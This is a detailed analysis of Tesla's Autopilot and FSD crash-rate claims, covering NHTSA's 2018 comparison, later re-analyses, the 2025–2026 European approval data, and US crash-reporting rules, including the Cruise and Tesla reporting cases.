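In May 2018, before it released the data, NHTSA distanced itself from Tesla's reading of the figure. The agency called its analysis a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" (Insurance Journal, 2018). It had made the comparison to check whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which could have justified further investigation.

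A rough calculation can be good enough for that purpose, but not if its errors hide the problem it is meant to find. Suppose the update in the invented fleet had made the cars 20% more dangerous, so that they had 24 crashes after it instead of 20. The analyst would still have calculated a fall of 28% and seen no reason to investigate.

After Whitfield published his analysis in February 2019, NHTSA said it was reviewing the report and would comment as appropriate. The technology site Hackaday wrote that the agency had retracted the claim, but NHTSA's response did not retract it. Smith told Claims Journal (2019) that an overworked agency had done a "back of the envelope calculation" that became more important than anyone intended.

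Tesla objected that Quality Control Systems had dismissed the data from all but 5,714 cars, and that those cars' driving made up about 0.5% of all the miles Teslas had driven by 2019. It also pointed to its own newer quarterly crash figures. Whitfield replied in Jalopnik's *Feds' Tesla Autosteer Safety Investigation Was Bullshit* that the report accounted for every car and that he had put all the data online. Tesla has a point about the 59% rise, which comes from 13% of the cars. But the criticism of NHTSA's method covers the whole dataset, and miles driven after 2016 don't correct a calculation made with earlier ones.

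Electrek's *Claim that Tesla’s crash rate dropped with Autopilot contested, Tesla responds* took Tesla's side, partly because its author trusted NHTSA more than what appeared to be a one-man company. But the counts are public, and anyone can check that NHTSA included 18 crashes from cars for which it had counted no earlier miles. Choosing between the numbers by trusting one source more would be reasonable if both were unexplained.

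### Whether Autosteer raised crashes

The re-analysis does not prove that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. The 59% rise is based on 96 crashes. If the crashes were independent, the 95% interval for the rise is about 4% to 140%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its size is very uncertain. Niedermeyer (2019), in *NHTSA’s Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*, considered the 40% claim debunked but called the evidence for a rise hardly definitive.

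The cars with complete records may also be unusual. After Autosteer was installed, they had 1.21 airbag crashes per million miles, while the rest of the fleet had 0.70. Cars that NHTSA classed as having Autosteer from the factory had 0.77, almost the same as the complete-record cars before installation. If Autosteer itself had caused the increase, the factory-equipped cars would probably have had a higher rate too. Hackaday's writer, a former government statistician, suggested that early adopters may have driven less cautiously or taken risks to try out the new feature.

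The press often repeated a more dramatic result from the report, that installing Autosteer multiplied the odds of an airbag crash by 2.4. This figure came from a logistic regression, a statistical model that tried to adjust for how far each car had driven. Crashes doubled from 32 to 64 while miles rose by about a quarter, so the adjustment should have lowered the increase from double to about 1.6 times. It raised the increase instead, because the cars in this dataset that drove further were less likely to crash. Quality Control Systems acknowledged that it had expected the opposite, and that this might mean the data were too inaccurate to trust. The simple comparison of crash rates is therefore safer to use.

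The dataset also included only cars that survived long enough to get Autopilot, so it left out any crash that destroyed a car before then but counted those that did so afterwards. This makes the earlier period look safer than it was and could account for part of the rise. Data on Teslas of the same age that never had Autopilot would have helped separate Autosteer's effect from other changes over time, but NHTSA did not ask for it.

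Even complete mileage records would have shown only when a car had Autosteer, not when the driver was using it. In its reply to the re-analysis, Tesla said the 5,714 cars accounted for about 0.5% of its total mileage and 1% of its Autopilot mileage, at a time when those totals were a little over 10 billion and 1 billion miles. That implies the cars drove roughly 50 million miles after installation, about 10 million of them on Autopilot. If Autopilot was on for only a fifth of the driving, it could not have prevented 40% of crashes even if it worked perfectly, unless that fifth was unusually dangerous.

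Insurance records, which don't depend on Tesla's mileage data, suggest a smaller effect. Quality Control Systems cites a 2018 analysis in which the Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by insurers, found 13% fewer collision claims for Model S cars with Autopilot enabled. The institute found no statistically significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property.

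### What NHTSA's endorsement added

The figure was far more persuasive coming from NHTSA than it would have been coming from Tesla, but the agency had no independent source for either the crashes or the miles. It could not easily have known whether Tesla had learned of every airbag crash. Whitfield points out that a car wrecked at high speed in a rural area might be unable to transmit anything. NHTSA contributed only the calculation, and got it wrong. Because the agency had withheld the counts, nobody outside it could discover the error for nearly two years.

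The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, had concluded in its report on the Williston crash that outsiders could not analyze or verify the performance data from such cars without the manufacturer's involvement. It recommended that NHTSA require companies to report their crashes together with the miles driven while the systems were on. Outside access is still limited. The Washington Post sued NHTSA to obtain Tesla's software versions and crash narratives, but a federal judge ruled in April 2026 that they were confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

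## Tesla's published crash rates

Tesla answered the criticism of the 40% claim partly by pointing to its own newer figures. It began publishing these in 2018, in short quarterly reports on how far its cars drove between crashes, and added a safety page about FSD in November 2025. In April 2026 European regulators received a far more detailed page of evidence, Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, named after the article of EU vehicle law that allows exemptions for new technology.

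All three rely on the cars' telemetry, also called telematics, and their definitions are similar:

| | Quarterly reports, from 2018 | FSD safety page, 2025 | European evidence page, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a crash | An airbag or other active restraint deploys | Major collision: an airbag or similar restraint deploys. Minor collisions are separate | The same, with a minor collision defined as a sudden speed change of at least 8 km/h and no deployment |
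| When the system counts as engaged | Autopilot was on within 5 seconds of impact | FSD was on within 5 seconds of impact | The same |
| Baseline | Teslas driven without Autopilot | Manually driven Teslas and an estimated US average | Manually driven Teslas in North America and Europe |
| Breakdown by road | None | Highway and non-highway | Four classes of road, with counts of crashes and miles |

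The choice of baseline has changed the results far more than any change in these definitions.

### Adjusting Autopilot's rates for road type and age

Tesla's quarterly reports gave only miles per crash, not the number of crashes or miles driven. From July 2018 to March 2021, Teslas on Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile, on average, than Teslas driven manually with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. But people used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where cars crash less often per mile with or without it. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), the transport researcher Noah Goodall calculated how much of the gap this could explain.

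He took the road mix from an MIT study that recorded 28 cars, most of them Teslas. About 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of manual miles. He took the difference in risk from a larger study that recorded 3,500 volunteers in their own cars. Those drivers had 2.01 times as many police-reportable crashes per mile off the freeway as on it.

In early 2021 Tesla reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million Autopilot miles. If 93% of those miles were on freeways, and Autopilot's crash rate was f there and 2.01f on other roads, then 0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9, and f is about 22.3. Americans in the larger study drove only 28% of their miles on freeways. With that mix, Autopilot's rate would be 0.28f + 0.72 × 2.01f, or about 38.6. The same adjustment raises the manual rate only from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual Tesla driving already had nearly the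 national mix. Over all eleven quarters, the adjustment reduces Autopilot's average advantage over manual driving from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters it makes Autopilot's rate slightly worse than the manual rate.

The 10% depends heavily on the figure of 2.01. Airbag crashes are closer to what Tesla counts, and the volunteers had slightly fewer of those per mile off the freeway than on it, so using them would leave the 43% intact. But the rates imply only about nine airbag crashes in the whole study. In Tesla's 2025 data, which include more than 12,000 airbag crashes in manually driven cars, the risk was about 3.5 times as high off the highway as on it. With that ratio, road mix alone would make Autopilot look 58% safer, more than Tesla reported. This doesn't show that Autopilot was dangerous, because Goodall had to treat every road with a 55 mph limit as a freeway and Tesla classifies roads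 differently. But the quarterly reports gave no good reason to think Autopilot prevented crashes.

Goodall also adjusted for age. Drivers under 25 crash about twice as often as average, and they make up 12% of licensed drivers but under 1% of Tesla owners. Adjusting Tesla's crash rates to the national age profile raised them by about 11%. This affects any comparison with the general public, but not a comparison between Autopilot and manual driving in Teslas, because it raises both rates.

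### The revision of January 2023

Tesla's early reports split manual driving into two categories, with and without active safety features. In 2021 Tesla began combining them into one category, driving without Autopilot, and in January 2023 it revised all the earlier reports to match. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compares the new figures with old ones preserved by the Internet Archive.

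A combined rate should fall between the two original rates, closer to the rate of the group that drove more miles. From mid-2018 to early 2021, the original rates averaged 48.7 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 69.7 without them. The revised rate averaged 71.3, which is higher than both.

The change made Autopilot look much better. In the original figures for the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's crash rate was 23.9, about half the manual rate of 48.8. After the revision, it was 21.6, about a fifth of the manual rate of 101.6.

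Tesla explained that it had found duplicate events, events in which no restraint had deployed, and invalid mileage records. Removing crashes lowers a crash rate and removing miles raises it, so these corrections could have moved the figures either way. Autopilot's crash rate fell by 3.6% on average.

Goodall examined the revised rate's implication that 86% of manual driving in the second quarter of 2020 took place without active safety features. That is hard to believe, because Teslas turn automatic emergency braking on at the start of every drive. In a survey of cars at service departments, researchers found 93% of front crash prevention systems switched on. Tesla can't have counted the features as active only when all of them were running, because some work only below 10 mph and others only above 40 mph. Goodall was left with the possibilities that Tesla used some other undisclosed rule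 or left out data.

Tesla's 2025 figures make the revision harder to explain, because cars without active safety features account for only 0.6% of its manual miles in North America. Tesla may have changed its definition of this group, since it now includes only cars that lack the features. Unless Tesla explains the revision, the original rate with active safety features remains the better baseline for those years.

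### Seven times safer than whom?

Tesla's November 2025 safety page separated highways from other roads, which dealt with part of Goodall's criticism. Its headline claims were that cars using FSD had seven times fewer major collisions, seven times fewer minor collisions and five times fewer off-highway collisions than an estimated US average.

In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety specialist Philip Koopman objected that the average American car, which Tesla used as its baseline, is more than 12 years old and lacks safety equipment that new cars have, so a new car of almost any make would compare well. To find out whether turning FSD on makes a Tesla safer, he compared Teslas using FSD with Teslas that had active safety features but did not have FSD engaged. On highways, this reduced FSD's advantage from 5.9 times to 1.8 times.

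The European dashboard makes it possible to extend his comparison. From January to October 2025, North American cars using FSD had one major highway collision every 8.5 million miles. The table compares that distance with four baselines:

| Highway baseline | Miles per major collision | FSD's distance as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| US average, as estimated on the safety page | 1.5 million | 5.7 |
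| Teslas without active safety features, North America | 1.6 million | 5.5 |
| Manually driven Teslas with active safety features, North America | 4.7 million | 1.8 |
| Manually driven Teslas with active safety features, Europe | 8.5 million | 1.0 |

Tesla's table for the European comparison shows no difference between FSD and manual driving on highways, although Tesla writes that FSD still outperforms manual driving on every class of road. On local streets the difference is 4%, which could easily be due to chance. FSD's crash rate is 16% lower on urban collectors, the busier streets within towns, and 43% lower on arterials, the main through roads. European roads are different, so this comparison can't show how FSD would perform there, but it does show that a European regulator had little reason to give weight to the factor of seven.

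Tesla defends its use of the US average as a supplement and calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid". Tesla is right to prefer that comparison, but it shows a much smaller advantage than the one Tesla advertises.

Tesla estimated the US average by dividing the miles driven by all American vehicles by the number of vehicles in crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Koopman pointed out that cars often need towing when no airbag has deployed. Tesla leaves such crashes out of its own count of major collisions, so the mismatch favors FSD. According to Sina Tech's *特斯拉被指夸大FSD安全数据,欧盟审批遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters investigation, Tesla compared airbag crashes with all crashes, including minor scrapes. Tesla's description of its method suggests a smaller mismatch. Tesla notes that police records miss many crashes, which biases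 the comparison against FSD. Neither side has measured the net effect of these errors.

The claim about minor collisions adds almost nothing to the claim about major ones. Tesla had no national count of minor collisions, so it multiplied the national average for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own manually driven cars. On the dashboard, that ratio is 3.05 for manual driving and 3.02 for FSD. Because these ratios are nearly equal, a sevenfold advantage in major collisions automatically produces a nearly identical one in minor collisions.

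### What remains after adjusting for road type

According to the dashboard, 63% of FSD miles in North America in 2025 were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles in cars with active safety features. Suppose FSD made no difference and every car crashed three times as often per mile off the highway as on it. With the highway rate set at 1, FSD's overall rate would be 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 3 = 1.74, and the manual rate would be 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.08. FSD's crash rate would be about 16% lower only because more of its miles were on highways.

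Tesla's reply to this criticism is to compare crash rates within each class of road. These are its figures for major collisions in North America from January to October 2025, with the overall rates calculated from its counts:

| Road class | Manual, with active safety features | FSD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.213 per million miles (2,430 collisions) | 0.118 (142) | −45% |
| Arterial | 0.459 (1,153) | 0.144 (29) | −69% |
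| Urban collector | 0.760 (6,275) | 0.383 (162) | −50% |
| Local street | 0.999 (2,810) | 0.597 (49) | −40% |
| All roads | 0.507 (12,668) | 0.200 (382) | −61% |

If FSD drivers had used the four classes of road in the same proportions as manual drivers, the overall difference would have been 48% instead of 61%, so road mix explains only part of the gap. The rest is unlikely to be due to chance, since the difference on each class of road is statistically significant. Minor collisions were also 48–59% less frequent with FSD.

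The evidence that FSD has been getting safer is weaker. Tesla emphasizes that the rate of major collisions fell on all three classes of non-highway road between 2024 and 2025. Only the fall on urban collectors, from 0.672 to 0.383 per million miles, was statistically significant. The highway rate rose by 17%, which could easily be due to chance because the 2024 data included only 29 highway collisions.

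Mileage in the quarterly tables drops steeply in the fourth quarter of both years. Tesla explains in the notes to its collision study, but not beside the mileage tables, that the data cover only January to October, so the "fourth quarter" is October alone. Tesla froze the dataset at that point for an audit with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, and used the same months of 2024 to keep the seasons comparable. The figures fit this explanation, since manual mileage in each fourth quarter is about a third of the third quarter's.

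The cut-off also ends the crash record just as version 14 of FSD was arriving. In October 2025, FSD had 15 major collisions on local streets in 13 million miles, slightly above the manual rate. In the previous nine months it had 34 in 69 million. One month on one class of road is weak evidence of a problem, particularly as FSD had only one major collision on arterials that month, in 30 million miles. Data from the following months would show whether the increase lasted.

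### What Tesla did not control for

Tesla acknowledges on the dashboard that its fleet comparisons do not control for traffic, weather and road surface, time of day, or the complexity of the driving situation, and that the results are "not... causal estimates from a randomized experiment". These factors matter because drivers choose when to use FSD. Koopman gives the example of sun glare, which human drivers find difficult and which reportedly makes FSD switch off, so those miles count as manual driving.

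Broad conditions such as darkness or rain probably can't account for all of the remaining gap. Suppose bad conditions make driving three times as dangerous and cover 30% of manual miles. If nobody ever used FSD in them, its crash rate would be about 38% lower even if it were no safer than manual driving. That is less than the 48% gap that remains after adjusting for roads, and people do use FSD at night and in the rain.

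Short, dangerous moments could have a larger effect. If 2% of manual miles, such as awkward turns and crowded junctions, were 50 times as dangerous as the rest, and drivers took over for all of them, FSD's crash rate would appear to be half the manual rate. Tesla's five-second rule would attribute some crashes after a takeover to FSD, but not those that happen later in a difficult stretch. Nobody outside Tesla knows how concentrated the danger is or how often drivers take over in those moments.

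The cars and drivers differ too. Tesla included FSD miles only from cars with its newer computer, Hardware 4, but included manual miles from older cars as well. Koopman suggested that people who pay for FSD may be older or more careful than other owners, or live where roads are safer.

Tesla could have made the groups more alike, as it did in its study of lane changes, where both groups consisted of Hardware 4 cars whose owners had opted in to FSD. Applying the same restriction to all collisions would be straightforward and would remove at least the differences between cars and owners. In the lane-change study, FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes, and manual drivers had 528 in 106 million. That is a reduction of 99%, compared with only 52% for all minor highway collisions. FSD may be exceptionally good at changing lanes, but drivers may also be making the difficult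 lane changes themselves, which matching the owners doesn't rule out.

### Supervision and missing crashes

Koopman also noted that a person is supposed to supervise FSD, which complicates any comparison with Waymo's driverless cars. As with any Level 2 system, FSD's crash rate reflects the software and the driver together. Tesla accepts this, and argues on the dashboard that driver monitoring, driver education and the ability to take over are all part of the system's safety, and that judging the software's manoeuvres alone would mischaracterise the system.

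That is a fair argument for a regulator deciding whether to allow a Level 2 system, because the driver and software will be on the road together. The appropriate baseline is then the same kind of driver in the same car with FSD off and the ordinary safety features on. But anyone who makes this argument can't also use the figures to claim that the software drives better than a person. The figures also can't show what would happen if drivers became less attentive as they grew used to FSD.

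Koopman's most serious complaint about the numerator is that the worst crashes may be missing from it, as Whitfield had warned about the Autosteer data. He knew of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data because the cars were too badly damaged. NHTSA has investigated such gaps. Tesla replies that all its cars use the same telemetry, so data losses should affect manual driving as well. It also describes the audit with RDW, which checked for duplicate events, confirmed which mode each car was in, and compared collisions with vehicle records. These checks can correct the reports Tesla received, but they may not reveal crashes for which no data arrived.

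Missing reports are unlikely to explain the overall gap in crash rates between FSD and manual driving. For them to do so, Tesla would have had to miss nearly half of all major collisions with FSD while recording almost all of those without it. Missing reports are a much more serious problem for counts of deaths, because the crashes most likely to go unrecorded are also the most likely to kill someone.

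Tesla does not publish a separate count of deaths, saying that the car's data do not record whether anyone was hurt. Koopman replied that Tesla must report deaths to NHTSA and would learn of many from lawsuits. At the 2025 national death rate, there would be about 21 deaths over the 1.9 billion FSD miles on the dashboard. If FSD were really seven times safer in this respect, there would be about three. Even an imperfect count could be enough to tell those figures apart.

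He also objected to the five-second rule, because NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes up to 30 seconds after the system was on. Tesla says five seconds is enough time for a driver to recognise a hazard and take control. A surprised driver may need longer, but a 30-second window would also include crashes unrelated to FSD. Publishing the counts for both windows would show whether the choice matters.

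Koopman concluded that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving. He wrote this before the dashboard appeared, when Tesla had published much less detail. The differences within road classes make it less likely that FSD is more dangerous, but they don't show how much of the reduction FSD caused.

### The evidence from European roads

Tesla had no European customers using FSD before the Dutch approval, so its European evidence comes from drives by its own engineers. They drove about 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries without a major or minor collision that Tesla attributed to the system's performance. At the rates on the dashboard, European owners driving manually would average 0.93 major and minor collisions over that distance and have about a 40% chance of having none. The engineers' record is therefore compatible with FSD being better than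 an ordinary driver, equally good or somewhat worse.

Tesla had too few miles to compare crash rates, so it compared events that it considers signs of danger, such as emergency braking, hard cornering, rapid acceleration and use of the horn. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) reports that seven traffic-safety researchers reviewed this work for Reuters. They considered honking and indicator use poor measures of crash risk and hard braking a better one, though its relation to crash rates is not well established. They also objected to comparing trained engineers with ordinary owners.

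The horn figures illustrate the problem. FSD can't sound the horn, and Tesla trains these engineers to intervene as little as possible, so they very likely honk less than owners driving themselves.

Automatic emergency braking is more informative, because the car triggers it when it detects an imminent collision. On European highways, the engineers' cars triggered it 92% less often than manually driven Teslas. On local streets, they triggered it slightly more often, 683 times per million miles compared with 654. The local-street estimate is based on only 37 events, so it can't show that FSD was worse there. Tesla's summary of the results emphasizes the reductions on other roads.

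Most of Tesla's crash evidence therefore came from North America, and RDW described the European version as "NOT comparable" with the American one, according to GB News' *Tesla's self-driving technology approved in Europe for first time*. A regulator could reasonably take the American record as a sign that a system of this type can work with a supervising driver, but it would be much less reasonable to apply a percentage from that record to the European version.

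### How European regulators responded

RDW approved FSD on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of testing. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) reported that the approval applied only in the Netherlands unless other countries recognised it. RDW concluded in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that the system was "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems" because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. It did not adopt Tesla's claim about human drivers. RDW also wrote that correct use contributes to road safety, so any benefit depends on how many people use the system correctly.

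Tesla continued to use the larger claims elsewhere. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reported that, soon after the Dutch approval, Tesla sent Swedish officials a presentation stating that cars using FSD travel more than seven times further between crashes than the average US driver. According to Sina Tech, the presentation also claimed that FSD could save 32,000 lives. Reuters' researchers objected that this estimate assumes replacing every vehicle in the US, including lorries and motorcycles, with a Tesla at least seven times safer. The estimate also assumes that deaths would fall in proportion to airbag crashes, and Tesla has published no evidence that they would.

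It is unclear how much these figures influenced the outcome. RDW told Reuters that it does not rely on marketing claims or outside statistics and that it had audited the data Tesla collected during testing. It did not say whether it had checked the American crash figures. Greek officials cited data from across the Atlantic when they announced plans to allow FSD. A Norwegian official, however, told Tesla owners that the company's statistics were hard to compare with official ones.

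Outsiders cannot easily check RDW's conclusion. Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed, according to Popa's *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026). The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026) reports that RDW offered a less in-depth review after Tesla disputed a bill for the work. RDW says it assesses all manufacturers objectively and independently.

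In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objected to the approval procedure because a committee meeting in private could extend a single national approval to the whole EU. In a later letter to ministers, ETSC argued that no public evidence showed a benefit beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires. Tesla's comparison with manually driven cars that have active safety features addresses that question, but it uses North American crashes and does not control for the differences described above.

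EU-wide approval requires 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. Germany's transport minister came out in favor in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*), and Italy's endorsement in November brought the number of supporting states to 12 (Prior, 2026, *Tesla Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). RDW also approved Tesla's request to reduce how far the software may exceed the speed limit (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). At the start of December the member states had not voted. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gave 15 December as a possible date and said that Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

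### A trial that would settle the question

ETSC's spokesman told Reuters that Tesla should give its raw data to universities before making safety claims. Researchers could then compare FSD and manual driving by the same owners, on the same stretches of road, at the same hour and in the same weather. Goodall had made a similar suggestion in his first study, involving anonymised driver information and samples of ordinary trips. Such a comparison would be a great improvement, but it could not remove the effect of drivers taking over because something looked dangerous.

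Tesla could measure FSD's effect on crashes by randomising its free trials, such as the one for about 1.5 million vehicles that came with version 14.2. A lottery could give half of the eligible cars the trial immediately and the other half later. Researchers would then compare all crashes in the two groups, whether or not FSD was on at the time, so the five-second rule would no longer matter. Drivers could still choose when to use FSD, but crashes while they were driving themselves would count in their group's total. Insurance and police records could supply crashes that the cars failed to transmit.

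The effect would be smaller than the percentages on the dashboard, because people would use FSD for only some of their driving. If they used it for a third of their miles and it halved the crash rate on those miles, the group with access would have about 17% fewer crashes overall. At the manual rate on the dashboard, detecting that difference in airbag crashes with 80% power would take about a billion miles in each group. If each car drove 1,000 miles a month, a trial with 1.5 million cars would need about six weeks.

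Detecting a 17% reduction in deaths would take much longer. At the national death rate, it would require about 47 billion miles in each group, and Tesla would probably replace the software several times before the cars had driven that far.

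## The US order to report crashes of automated vehicles

Tesla decides what goes into its own safety statistics, but the US regulator NHTSA also requires it and other companies to report certain crashes. The agency has done so since 2021 under its Standing General Order, in order to spot possible defects early.

NHTSA's older rules were poorly suited to tracking crashes of automated vehicles. Under the early warning rules, manufacturers report deaths and injuries once a quarter, and only when someone has made a claim or alleged a defect. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, those reports don't identify which vehicles have automation, and they arrive too late for investigators to follow up promptly.

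### Which crashes companies must report

The order's legal basis is the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which lets NHTSA demand reports from anyone "by general or special order". The order binds only the companies it names, so owners and drivers have no duty to report under it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) reports 106 named companies, including carmakers, equipment suppliers and robotaxi operators.

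A crash can be reportable if it happened on a public road in the US and the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The severity that triggers a report depends on the level of automation:

| | Level 2 systems | Levels 3 to 5, including robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Report due within five days | A death, a person taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, plus any crash after which a vehicle needed towing |
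| Report due by the 15th of the next month | None | Other crashes in which damage probably exceeds $1,000, or the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Reports NHTSA expects per year | 3,704 from 43 companies | 5,425 from 67 companies |

NHTSA defines a crash broadly, so that companies have little room to exclude incidents. A car that brakes sharply and touches nothing still counts as involved in a crash if somebody alleges that its braking made other vehicles collide.

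The deadlines run from the day the company has notice of the crash, so a company that first hears of a crash after six months can report it then without breaking the order. Notice can come from the car's telematics, a customer, a news story or a lawsuit, and the company must report even if it hasn't verified the allegation.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month as spreadsheets that give the company, the vehicle, the month, the road conditions and a description of the crash. It removes personal information such as the exact date. Companies can also ask it to treat three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash.

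### What changed in June 2025

NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025, and the latest version took effect on 16 June 2025. Until then, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to update those reports. Robotaxi operators had to report every crash, however minor, and companies with nothing to report had to file a monthly form confirming it.

The agency dropped the one-day deadline because companies had to keep staff on call on weekends and holidays to meet it, while the agency often did not follow up until several days later. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about the most notable crashes, and the change is sensible if they continue to do so.

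Three other changes reduce the number of reports. A Level 2 crash no longer has to be reported just because a vehicle needed towing, and a robotaxi operator can usually leave out a crash in which another vehicle hit its car and did little damage. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. A fall in the count after June 2025 is therefore not evidence that the roads became safer.

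### Why the counts cannot rank manufacturers

When NHTSA first published the data in June 2022, Tesla had 273 Level 2 crashes, Honda had 90 and Subaru had 10, according to The Autopian's *Tesla Has The Most Crashes In NHTSA's First Advanced Driver Assist Study*. Streetsblog USA's *Fed AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety* (2022) put Tesla's share at about 70%. These counts don't show that Tesla's system was the most dangerous.

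Tesla owners may simply have used driver assistance far more than Honda owners, and companies don't have to report mileage.

Mileage would not be enough, because a company reports only the crashes it learns of. NHTSA examined this problem in its Autopilot investigation, EA22-002, which it closed in April 2024. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that Tesla mostly receives crash data by telematics when an airbag or a similar device has fired. Only 18% of police-reported US crashes in 2021 involved an airbag deployment. Even in a severe crash, the car can't send data if the impact destroys the antenna or there is no mobile signal. Investigators found that Tesla's telematics had missed some crashes that happened with Autopilot on.

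Tesla doesn't have to report many of the other 82% of crashes, because they are minor collisions, which the order doesn't cover for Level 2 systems. The crashes most likely to go unreported are those that the order covers even if no airbag deploys, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and those that wreck the car's transmitter.

Most of Tesla's competitors know even less. The majority of the Level 2 manufacturers that NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to file a claim after a crash. Suppose two makers' cars drive the same distance with driver assistance on. Maker A has good telematics, while maker B waits for customers to complain:

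| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable crashes | 100 | 200 |
| Share the maker learns of | 90% | 15% |
| Reports sent to NHTSA | 90 | 30 |

Maker A's cars crash half as often, but it files three times as many reports. Dividing by miles doesn't correct the error, because both makers have the same mileage. A company in maker B's position also has a reason not to improve its telematics, since its report count would rise sixfold if its telematics were as good as maker A's.

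NHTSA wrote that differences in telematics data collection did not fully account for the gap between Tesla and other makers, but it published no estimate of how much remained. Its investigators looked at the circumstances of individual crashes, including how long a hazard had been visible and whether the driver had reacted, rather than comparing counts.

The counts also include crashes that the automation didn't cause. Of the 956 alleged Autopilot crashes it reviewed, NHTSA attributed 165 to another vehicle and set aside 131 for lack of information. Another 81 were unrelated to the investigation or happened when Autopilot was not fully engaged.

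Robotaxi operators monitor their own fleets closely, so they are more likely to learn of a crash. Researchers can therefore calculate more reliable crash rates for companies such as Waymo that also publish their mileage.

### What Cruise left out

A company can also report a crash on time but omit the most important part. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging.

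Another driver had caused the first impact, and even a good automated car might have been unable to avoid the second. But the dragging happened because the car's software set it moving again after it had stopped, with a person underneath. Someone reading the reports Cruise filed would have attributed the incident to bad luck rather than a defect. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how they behaved after a collision.

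California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of the crash. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had meant to let officials see the dragging for themselves in a video. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody pointed out what the officials had missed. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators rather than a plan to deceive them. The connection problems might explain confusion in the meetings, but not why the written reports left out the dragging.

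### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's reporting, numbered AQ25002, because many of its reports concerned crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. At the time, the order required companies to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. Tesla had sent many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It told the agency that a data collection problem had caused the delays and that it had fixed it, as Claims Journal also reported.

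In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent that October, NHTSA lists well over 100 reports and asks when Tesla first had notice of each crash. If the data was already in Tesla's systems, the reports were late and Tesla broke the rules. But NHTSA had preliminary information that faulty communication modules in some cars may have prevented data from arriving. In those cases Tesla might have met the deadline even though NHTSA learned of the crash months afterwards.

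In the letter, NHTSA also asks whether Tesla has finished searching its older data for crashes it should have reported. It asks why Tesla filed no report on a crash that killed four people, which Tesla had blamed on a drunk driver. The Independent had written about the crash, and a news story can count as notice.

Such delays may postpone safety improvements. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a separate investigation, describes a fatal crash on 28 November 2023 that Tesla reported seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects when glare or dust has impaired the cameras. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes in the investigation. If Tesla began this work because it had discovered the fatal crash, discovering it earlier could have brought the update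 forward by months. At least one of the seven mandated reports cited in the investigation is also on the audit's list of potentially late reports.

Tesla told the same investigators that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes Tesla may therefore have under-reported crashes for part of the period.

Tesla's answers to the audit letter were due on 21 November 2025, and the agency's inquiry was still open when Electrek wrote about a crash from May 2026. The law allows penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The maximum for a related series of violations is about $139 million, almost a hundred times what Cruise paid NHTSA.

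### Redacted reports of fatal crashes

Even when Tesla reports a crash promptly, the public learns little about what happened. Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* found nearly 4,000 Tesla crashes in the order's data. The narrative, the software version and the operating-conditions field were redacted in 99.9% of the reports. Without the version, readers can't tell whether a driver was using Autopilot or FSD.

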